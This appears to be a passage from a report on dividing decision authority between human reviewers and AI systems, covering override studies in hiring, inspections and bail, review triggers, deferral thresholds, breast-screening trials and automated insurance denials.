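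Adding AI may also change which people hold authority. In Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim's model in *Strategic automation and decision making authority*, more access to automation leads firms to centralize their decisions. A clerk could therefore lose authority to head office as well as to the software.

The prediction about effort probably holds despite most of these complications, because it depends only on people putting less work into things that rarely count. Whether their extra work improves the decision is a separate question, and the model's answer to it is an assumption.

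### What happens when people overrule algorithms

If people overruled algorithms mainly because they knew something the algorithms didn't, those who overruled them more often should get better results. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) looked for this pattern in 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. The firms introduced a computerized test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They told hiring managers to take the rating into account but let them hire whom they liked.

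The firms introduced the test at different places and times, which made it possible to compare similar workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This matters because the median worker in these jobs left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went unhired. Across 445 managers, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. Among the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that these hires were more productive.

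The study wasn't an experiment, and managers who make many exceptions may differ in other ways. The data also didn't record job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only the applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. They also compared people from the same pool. Green applicants whom a manager passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and that difference was statistically uncertain.

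*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, describes a pilot with restaurant inspectors in a large US city. The same team's preliminary draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), gives the details. In early 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants they planned to visit. The city mixed their top choices in random order with the top choices of two algorithms. One algorithm used only each restaurant's average number of past violations, while the other added data from the review site Yelp and used a more complex model.

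Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violations, weighted by severity. The algorithms' choices averaged about 5 more, and the simple algorithm did about as well as the complex one. But inspectors were half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, so the city lost much of the benefit. Dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain this, because the city hadn't told the inspectors that an algorithm had picked any of the restaurants.

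The inspectors might have had good reasons, such as saving travel time or catching up on overdue visits, but the draft reports little evidence that they did better on these goals. The published abstract is slightly more favorable, stating that inspectors partly had other organizational goals in mind but did not substantially improve on them overall. The sample was also small and incomplete, as inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants the city assigned. The researchers found little evidence that the inspectors' choice of which restaurants to visit explained the whole gap.

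The most informative evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

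It is hard to tell whether those overrides were right. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether that person would have misbehaved. A lenient judge will also see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases more people. The researchers could deal with both problems because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved from similar defendants whom other judges released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

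On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for apparently similar defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

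This complicates any rule that gives everyone the same right to override. Most defendants would have been better served if most judges had followed the algorithm, but requiring every judge to follow it would also have prevented useful overrides by the few who improved on it. A court could in principle give more freedom to judges with a good record, but it would need years of outcomes to identify them. Experience and political affiliation wouldn't help, because the better judges were like the others in both. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, though that seems a poor basis for deciding who may override the algorithm.

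Public pressure doesn't seem to improve how judges use recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

These are single settings, but laboratory results are broadly similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination fell short on decision tasks and did significantly better on content-creation tasks. It beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person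 made the result worse when the AI alone was better.

Outperforming the better of the person and the AI is a demanding standard, and the combinations did usually outperform people working alone. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about the other three arrangements. The experiments also predate the models of 2026. With stronger AI, giving a person the final say will probably lower accuracy in more decisions, except where the person knows something the AI doesn't.

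More recent research has done little to fill the gap. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found that only 14 gave direct evidence on how firms allocate decision authority. That literature is mostly about industry, so the count may miss work on courts and welfare offices. Still, the best field studies concern simple scores and tests, and a judge may not use a long written recommendation the way she uses a number.

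For the benefits office, the arithmetic is strict. If reviewers see every claim, with catch rate $c$ and wrong-override rate $w$, their overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

$$50c > 950w, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 19w.$$

Reviewers who catch 60% of the AI's errors make the office more accurate as long as they override fewer than about 3.2% of its correct recommendations. Reviewers who override at random reject correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rate, which falls far short of this standard. The judges who did worse than a coin flip would not improve accuracy here, even if they were sincere.

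### Allocating by risk and ambiguity

Managers rarely have evidence this detailed when they assign authority, so they use rules of thumb. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) offers one, the AI Decision Matrix. MIT CISR, a research centre on how companies use information technology, developed the matrix from about 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how much harm a wrong answer does and how hard it is to reverse).

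- When both are low, the company automates the decision, and a person watches for patterns. At One New Zealand, a telecoms company, an AI agent sorts customers into groups for marketing campaigns.
- When ambiguity is low and risk is high, the AI acts within firm limits, and people monitor it and handle exceptions. One New Zealand lets agents upgrade customers' plans in some cases, under a rule that they must never get a price wrong.
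- When ambiguity is high and risk is low, people experiment with AI and judge the results, as with ideas for advertisements.
- When both are high, people lead and AI supports them with analysis, as with trade-offs between cost and reliability in the phone network.

The matrix is useful because it makes managers discuss the stakes before they automate. But it is based on what executives said they do, without data on whether companies that follow it make better decisions. It also defines high risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, which are mostly risks to the company. Wrongly refusing a housing claim may do the office almost no harm, particularly if the claimant doesn't appeal, so an office that applied this definition literally could classify the refusal as low risk and automate it. The definition therefore has to include the claimant's loss.

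Ambiguity is also harder to judge in advance than the matrix suggests. The example claim looked clear until the claimant phoned about her reduced hours. Sorting decisions by class is a reasonable start, but the office still needs a way to move a single case from the AI to a person when new information arrives.

### Reasons for human authority that do not rest on accuracy

Someone could accept all the evidence on overrides and still want a judge to decide bail. One reason is that accuracy can only be measured against a target, which someone has to choose. In the bail study the target was fairly clear, because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The target is less clear for restaurant inspections because, as Glaeser and colleagues point out, past violations may partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. An algorithm could then predict recorded violations very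 well while repeatedly sending inspectors to owners who once had a strict inspector. Choosing the target means deciding what the organization owes people, and someone with a recognized right to make that decision should make it.

Legitimacy is another reason, because legislatures and voters give authority to particular officials, and a defendant can address a judge, appeal her ruling or vote her out. This argument is strongest in courts and public offices. It is weaker in private firms, though regulators and customers also expect particular people at a bank to decide. The argument doesn't show that elected judges decide well, and the election study is a reminder that answering to voters can change decisions without improving them.

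People also have a claim to reasons they can contest. If the office tells a claimant that her employer's January pay record shows too much income, she can send in her February payslip. An AI system can give the same reason, and for a simple income rule it may well be the true one. But someone has to be able to hear her answer and change the result. A reviewer who signed the refusal without reading it can repeat the AI's reason but not defend it.

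None of this justifies nominal review, and an office that gives its reviewers real authority should be open about the drawbacks. In the bail study, judicial discretion led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct, some of it new crimes with victims. Defenders of that discretion should explain why it is worth the added harm or how judges could reduce that harm.

The reasons also apply more strongly to some decisions than to others. Someone who is refused housing support may want a human to explain why, and may have evidence that the AI was not given, while few people who receive the support they asked for will want that explanation. A sensible arrangement for the benefits office would probably let the AI approve clear claims by itself but require a person to make every refusal, with people setting the income rules in both cases. The AI would approve some claims by mistake, which can harm claimants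 if the office later asks for its money back. The office would have to decide beforehand who bears that loss.

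## Which cases go to a human first

A *review trigger* is a rule, fixed in advance, that sends a case to a human. If the benefits office lets its AI approve clear claims but requires a person to make every refusal, it already has one. Other triggers use the money at stake, the AI's confidence or a random draw. Without such a rule, whoever is on duty will choose the cases, and on a busy day will have good reason to choose the quick ones.

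### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Input | In the benefits office | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Size of the possible loss | Awards above a set amount | Misses small sums that matter greatly to the claimant |
| Irreversibility | Whether anyone can undo the harm | Claimants with an eviction date | The office treats a right of appeal as proof that it can undo the harm |
| Low confidence | The AI's confidence in its own output | Confidence below 80% | Misses confident errors |
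| Unusual input | Difference from past cases | A claimant paid in two currencies | Flags odd but easy claims and misses wrong data on an ordinary form |
| Disagreement | An independent assessment | A clerk who hasn't seen the AI's answer reaches another one | Both assessments contain the same mistake |
| Adverse outcome | The AI's recommendation | Every refusal | Misses wrong approvals |
| Random selection | A lottery | One claim in 50 | Finds few errors per hour of work |

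Stakes and irreversibility determine how much harm an error would do, while low confidence, unusual inputs and disagreement suggest how likely one is. An office needs both kinds of information, because if it reviews only large awards, it will spend hours on claims that the AI rarely gets wrong, and if it reviews only doubtful claims, it will give a doubtful change of a few dollars the same attention as a doubtful eviction case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, which seems the right test for triggers too.

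Offices can easily misjudge irreversibility because they tend to think of their own procedures, and a successful appeal doesn't bring back a lost flat.

A trigger that sends unusual cases to a human first is useful because AI systems are often less reliable on cases unlike those in their training data. But it can flag strange claims that are easy to decide and miss problems that look normal, such as an out-of-date pay record. It can also be unfair to people with unusual lives, such as seasonal workers, who will wait longer for an answer if the office keeps flagging them.

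Disagreement between two assessments is informative only if they tend to fail on different cases, so a second AI system may not add much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialized grading model with several large language models and found that they were wrong on the same cases. A clerk can give a more independent opinion, provided she forms it before seeing the AI's answer. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read the images without the AI's results, and an image with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it.

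A rule that sends adverse outcomes to a human first is simple, but the office has to decide what counts as adverse. If only outright refusals count, the AI could halve an award or ask for yet another document without human review.

Random selection is an inefficient way to find errors. Twenty random claims contain one wrong recommendation on average, and reviewing them at 36 minutes each would take a tenth of the reviewers' day. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it can catch errors that no other trigger was designed to find, and it shows how many errors the office misses.

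### Why confidence triggers miss confident errors

In the example claim, nothing in the January pay record suggested that the claimant's hours had since changed. A confidence score usually reflects how clearly the available data support an answer, so it may not fall when the data are outdated or incomplete.

A confidence trigger limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If the office reviews only outputs below some confidence level, and a share $s$ of the AI's errors lies above that level, even perfect reviewers can catch at most $1-s$ of the errors.

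Sending only low-confidence answers to a human can miss a large share of errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the "buried" arm of the test, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more, so a rule that sent only answers below 80 to a human would have missed them. A provisional recheck of which answers were wrong lowered that share to about half, so the figure depends a good deal on the scoring.

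Models also differ in how often they are wrong with high confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 0.3% of all answers from Claude Fable 5.2, 3.1% and 3.3% from two Gemini 4 models, and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek model was right only 5% of the time, so sending every answer below 80% confidence to a person would have caught most of its errors, but the person would have had to review about nine cases in ten. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), ChatGPT, running the older GPT-5.2, was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 6.7% of legal cases, the lowest share among the systems tested. Meta AI had the highest, at 31.7%.

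Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking two small language models each of a set of medical questions 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. This method misses mistakes that a model makes every time.

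An office should therefore check how many errors fall above the cutoff in its own past claims before it relies on a confidence trigger. It will also have to repeat the check. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold.

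### When a review is worth its cost

With an estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong about a claim, an office can work out whether a review would pay. The calculation uses five quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that the AI output is wrong.
- $L$ is the loss from a wrong decision.
- $c$ is the cost of one review.
- $q$ is the catch rate.
- $f$ is the wrong-override rate.

(In the earlier inequality for this office, $c$ stood for the catch rate and $w$ for the wrong-override rate.)

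If the output is wrong, the reviewer corrects it with probability $q$ and saves $L$, which is worth $pqL$ on average. If the output is right, the reviewer spoils it with probability $f$, at an average cost of $(1-p)fL$. Review pays when

$$pqL - (1-p)fL > c.$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(qL + fL) > c + fL$, so the office should review a claim when $p$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{c + fL}{qL + fL}.$$

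Suppose that a wrong decision costs 5,000 dollars and a review costs 40 dollars.

| Reviewer | Catch rate ($q$) | Wrong-override rate ($f$) | Threshold ($p^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.8% |
| Careful | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.4% |
| Hurried | 0.3 | 0.02 | 8.75% |

The AI is wrong about 5% of the office's claims, so a careful review would pay on an average claim and a hurried one would not. It's true that a hurried review should also cost less than 40 dollars. But even if it were free, the threshold would be

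$$\frac{f}{q+f} = \frac{0.02}{0.32} = 6.25\%,$$

which is still above 5%. On an average claim, the hurried reviewer does more harm by changing correct recommendations than good by fixing wrong ones.

The perfect reviewer in the table matches an older result about machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections (where the machine declines to answer) and correct readings, and looked for the best system overall. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) then described the best rule for rejecting cases, now known as Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs $r$, the machine should reject a case when its best answer has a probability of $1-r$ or less. With $r = 40/5{,}000 = 0.008$, the AI would decide alone only if it was more than 99.2% likely to be right, which matches the 0.8% threshold. Chow's rule assumes a fixed cost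 for each rejection, but an office with fallible reviewers also has to count the errors they miss and the ones they add, which raises the threshold above 0.8%.

To apply the rule, the office needs to know only which side of the threshold a claim falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection costs 0.2, so the machine should answer if it is more than 80% sure, whether it is 88% or 96% sure. The cost can also vary between cases, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a claim with a 90-page file could have a higher threshold than one with two payslips.

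But *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. The evidence on confident errors suggests that the probabilities are often wrong.

The benefits office has another reason to use separate thresholds, because its two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Suppose that a wrong refusal costs 5,000 dollars, counting the claimant's losses, and a wrong approval costs 1,000. When the AI recommends refusal, a careful reviewer can prevent the larger loss and risks causing only the smaller one:

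$$p^* = \frac{40 + 0.02 \times 1{,}000}{0.8 \times 5{,}000 + 0.02 \times 1{,}000} = 1.5\%.$$

When the AI recommends approval, the losses change places:

$$p^* = \frac{40 + 0.02 \times 5{,}000}{0.8 \times 1{,}000 + 0.02 \times 5{,}000} = 15.6\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is wide enough to support reviewing most refusals and few approvals.

### Systems that learn when to defer

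The formula uses the same catch rate for every claim, but the real rate usually varies. Reviewers may be good at spotting old pay records but very bad at spotting forged ones. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, accounts for this variation. The system learns from past cases that record both the right answer and a human expert's decision, and it sends the human the cases where the human is likely to do better than the system.

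A claim can be very likely to be wrong and still not be worth reviewing if nothing in the file would let a reviewer notice the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) considers which claims to review under a fixed budget, where the aim is to avoid leaving wrong answers below the cutoff for inspection.

Most of this research considers one model and one human, and learns the rule for referring cases from past data, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). Newer work accounts for reviewers' limited time. In Saketos and colleagues' model, cases referred to a human join a queue. The system refers a case only if the expected harm from an AI error exceeds the combined burden of the review and the extra delay for everyone else. As the queue grows, the AI decides more of the doubtful cases itself.

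The same idea fits the formula for the benefits office. If one more case in the queue costs the other claimants $k$, the office should replace $c$ with $c + k$. With $k$ at 200 dollars, the careful reviewer's threshold rises from 3.4% to

$$\frac{40 + 200 + 100}{4{,}100} = 8.3\%.$$

This means that whether a claim gets a human review might depend on how busy the office is that day. The office can publish the rule in advance, but a claimant may still object that the length of the queue has nothing to do with her case. For refusals, hiring more reviewers or accepting a delay would probably be better.

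Saketos and colleagues also address the lack of feedback when a system accepts the AI's answers without human review. If a few lucky results make the AI look reliable on some type of case, the system may stop sending that type to people and never detect the error. Their method starts with a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy and keeps referring cases to people until enough reviews have come back. On the medical questions, a system that trusted the model's confidence without checking it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.

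Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. In the paper's system, a reviewer's accuracy is modeled as rising briefly while she warms up, then falling with each case. The system keeps her total workload within set limits and gives some hard cases to the AI once she is too tired to do better than the AI. It beat methods that assume constant human accuracy.

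Neither study used real reviewers. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right, and Zhang and colleagues simulated reviewer fatigue. An office can still use the main lessons by considering the queue when it sets the threshold and by continuing to check some of the cases that look safe.

### Reviewing a fifth of the claims

The benefits office can now compare two ways to use its 7,200 minutes of review time. The catch rates, the wrong-override rate and the trigger's accuracy are all assumptions. In particular, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch far more when they have five times as long.

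If reviewers check all 1,000 claims for 7.2 minutes each, assume that they catch 30% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct recommendations. They correct $50 \times 0.3 = 15$ errors and add $950 \times 0.02 = 19$ new ones, so the number of wrong decisions is

$$50 - 15 + 19 = 54.$$

The office would have done slightly better with no review at all.

Now suppose that triggers flag 200 claims, which contain 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers have 36 minutes for each, and assume that they catch 80% of the errors, with the same wrong-override rate. They correct $30 \times 0.8 = 24$ errors and add $170 \times 0.02 = 3.4$, leaving

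$$50 - 24 + 3.4 = 29.4$$

wrong decisions. About 20 of those 29 are in claims that nobody saw.

The improvement comes partly from the extra time and partly from the trigger. If the office picked 200 claims at random, they would contain only 10 errors. Reviewers would correct 8 of these and introduce 3.8 new ones, leaving 45.8 wrong decisions. Under these assumptions, giving reviewers more time prevents about 8 of the 54 wrong decisions, and a good trigger prevents another 16. Reviewing every claim would work as well as reviewing the flagged fifth only if reviewers could catch about 79% of the errors in 7.2 minutes per claim.

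The 800 unflagged claims have an error rate of $20/800 = 2.5\%$. This is below the careful reviewer's threshold of 3.4%, so on the assumed costs the office would be right not to review them. But each wrong approval among the 20 errors still loses the office money, and each wrong refusal means someone loses support without anyone having looked at their case. Sending every refusal to a reviewer would prevent the second outcome, but refusals could then fill most of the 200 places. If the AI recommended 300 refusals a day, reviewers would have only 24 minutes for each and no time left for doubtful approvals.

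### Two triggers in breast screening

The best-tested triggers are in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the vast majority show no cancer. AI can help decide which images most need the extra attention.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

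Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the number found is a poor measure of benefit. A better one is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. But the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI support also found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%).

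The trial can't separate the effect of the trigger from that of the marks on the images. The trigger also has a weakness that resembles confident error. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of the AI used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% and the newer version to 93.5%. Of the interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, both versions gave a score of 10 to about 45%. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader under the MASAI rule, though some were probably not visible to anyone at the time.

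In Germany's PRAIM study, disagreement between the radiologist and the AI could trigger a second look. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The radiologist first read the image without the AI's marks. If she saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look again, and she could accept or reject it. The software also tagged more than half of the images as normal before anyone read them.

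| Stage of the PRAIM alert | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the image highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1 in 155 women in the whole AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on images in the alert category and 16 seconds on images tagged "normal", among which they also found 20 cancers. At publication, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

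Overall, radiologists using AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for tests. More than half of the extra cancers were at the earliest stage and had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these might never have become dangerous.

PRAIM was not a randomized trial, and radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read images tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to comparable examinations. Their result held up in several checks, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI's, and the software's maker took part in the study.

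The GEMINI study shows that the choice of trigger depends heavily on whether a clinic wants to find more cancers or reduce its workload. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an extra human reading prompted by the AI found more cancers but increased the workload by 6% and callbacks by 11.3%. In a simulation, using the AI to replace the second reader on some images cut the workload by up to 44%, with one cancer missed. Actual savings may be smaller. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that halving the readings in Norway would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes about a minute or less and they have many other duties.

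These results support spending more review time on some cases than others, but they don't justify leaving claims unread. In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist read every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the images tagged "normal", but this was a retrospective calculation. Screening programmes can also count many of their mistakes because a missed cancer often shows up within a few years, whereas the office may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim if the claimant accepts the decision.

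A larger test of the MASAI approach began in November 2026. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a study of nearly 700,000 women over three years to find out whether most images need only one specialist.

Another recent trial, the Swedish study ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to choose who should get a better test. The AI examined 59,810 mammograms that radiologists had cleared and rated 7.6% of the women as at high risk of a missed cancer. According to Infobae's *Cáncer de mama* (2026), 1,315 of these women took part in a randomized comparison. The rate of late detection was 26 per 1,000 with routine screening and 5 per 1,000 among those offered an MRI scan. Those rates rest on a few dozen late cancers at most, but the difference is large. The MRI scan gave doctors information that the mammogram didn't contain. In the benefits office, the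 equivalent would be to phone the claimant instead of reading her file a second time.

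## What the reviewer needs to judge a case

The benefits office plans to review a fifth of its claims, on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have 36 minutes per claim and 30% when they have 7.2. Extra time alone won't produce that difference. A reviewer who can see only the AI's summary will spend the extra time rereading it, and one who has to write a page to justify every override may let a doubtful result stand. An organization determines most of what reviewers can see, how long they have and how much work an override takes when it buys the software and plans the staffing.

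### Minutes per case

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check certain bills. It compares the test a doctor has billed for with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that test necessary. If the codes don't match, a company doctor signs a denial. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total, that comes to

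$$300{,}000 \times 1.2 = 360{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ hours}.$$

At the benefits office's 7.2 minutes per claim, the same number of cases would take 36,000 hours.

A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and former Cigna employees said the doctors didn't open the files. They signed denials in batches, and one former doctor said 50 took about 10 seconds. Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

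Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay for cheap tests instead. The review formula for the benefits office would also rule out a review that costs more than it saves. But PxDx let Cigna skip the review and still refuse the claim. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about 2.4 million dollars. That is roughly 135 dollars per refusal, probably less than a proper review would have cost.

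Cigna rejects this account and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On a page about the process, Cigna says that the software only matches codes, involves no AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that no patient goes without care because the review comes after treatment, that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. In court it called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

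Even if much of this is true, it doesn't answer the complaint about time. The software can pay 94% of claims automatically while doctors spend about a second on each of the others. Whether code matching counts as AI also matters little, because the doctor gets a ready-made denial to sign either way. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

An office can work out a minimum review time by adding up the time each step takes. Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office needs 5 minutes to read an ordinary file, 2 to write a reason and 10 for a phone call. With 7.2 minutes per claim, she can read the file and write a reason but has no time to call anyone. With 36, she can also call both the claimant and the employer and still have 9 minutes left. Reviewer 14 needed only 9 minutes for the example claim because the file already contained a note of the claimant's call.

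When reviewers have too little time, they decide for themselves how to spend it. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or looking for points the AI had awarded unjustly. They also liked picking the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though this is unlikely to find the worst errors.

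A caseload plan also has to count the work the AI adds. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, worried that clinicians would have to cross-check every area an AI system highlights on a chest X-ray. Some preferred to have a clinician read the scan and the AI check the reading for mistakes.

### Evidence and expertise

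One of the Cigna denials concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. The test had confirmed that he had a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it wasn't "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which nobody could have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and decided that the test was justified, and Cigna then paid.

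The evidence that settled the case existed when the first doctor signed the denial. The second doctor cited the records but still applied the rule as written, so access to the evidence was not enough. The doctor from outside Cigna asked whether this patient had needed the test. We can't estimate from one case, selected by a reporter, how often a proper reading would change the result. But the case does show how a second reviewer at the same company can uphold a wrong denial.

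Material prepared by an AI can be a good basis for review, perhaps better than a colleague's hurried notes, so reviewers don't always have to work from the original evidence alone. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulated trial of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. AMIE gave no individual medical advice and left the decision to a primary care physician, who reviewed the consultation afterwards. Other clinicians conducted consultations under the same restriction. The supervising physicians strongly preferred AMIE's consultations, which also scored better. But the trial compared only second-hand material, so it doesn't show what the supervising physicians would have learned by talking to the patients themselves.

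A sensible rule for the benefits office is to let reviewers start from the AI's summary but show them the payslips, letters and call notes on the same screen. Allegheny County's child welfare staff, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, had similar access to original records. Reviewers with 50 claims a day will rarely check the originals if they have to request them from another department.

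The reviewer also has to understand the evidence. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises that the person overseeing a system should have the necessary expertise. A useful test is whether she could decide the case without the AI, because if she couldn't, she has no basis for disagreeing with it.

But expertise doesn't protect against bad advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33–48% of cases. In another study it cites, physicians read heart tracings more accurately when the computer's advice was correct, but when the advice was occasionally wrong, their accuracy fell far below what they achieved without help. These systems were older and weaker, but people may well find it harder to reject advice from a system that is usually better than they are.

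### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. IPIC applies fixed "business rules" to migrants' records and recommends what officials should consider doing next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

Privacy International, a London charity, spent a year requesting documents about the tool under freedom of information law. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The charity argues that officials with backlogs and demanding targets will be tempted to accept recommendations because accepting is less work.

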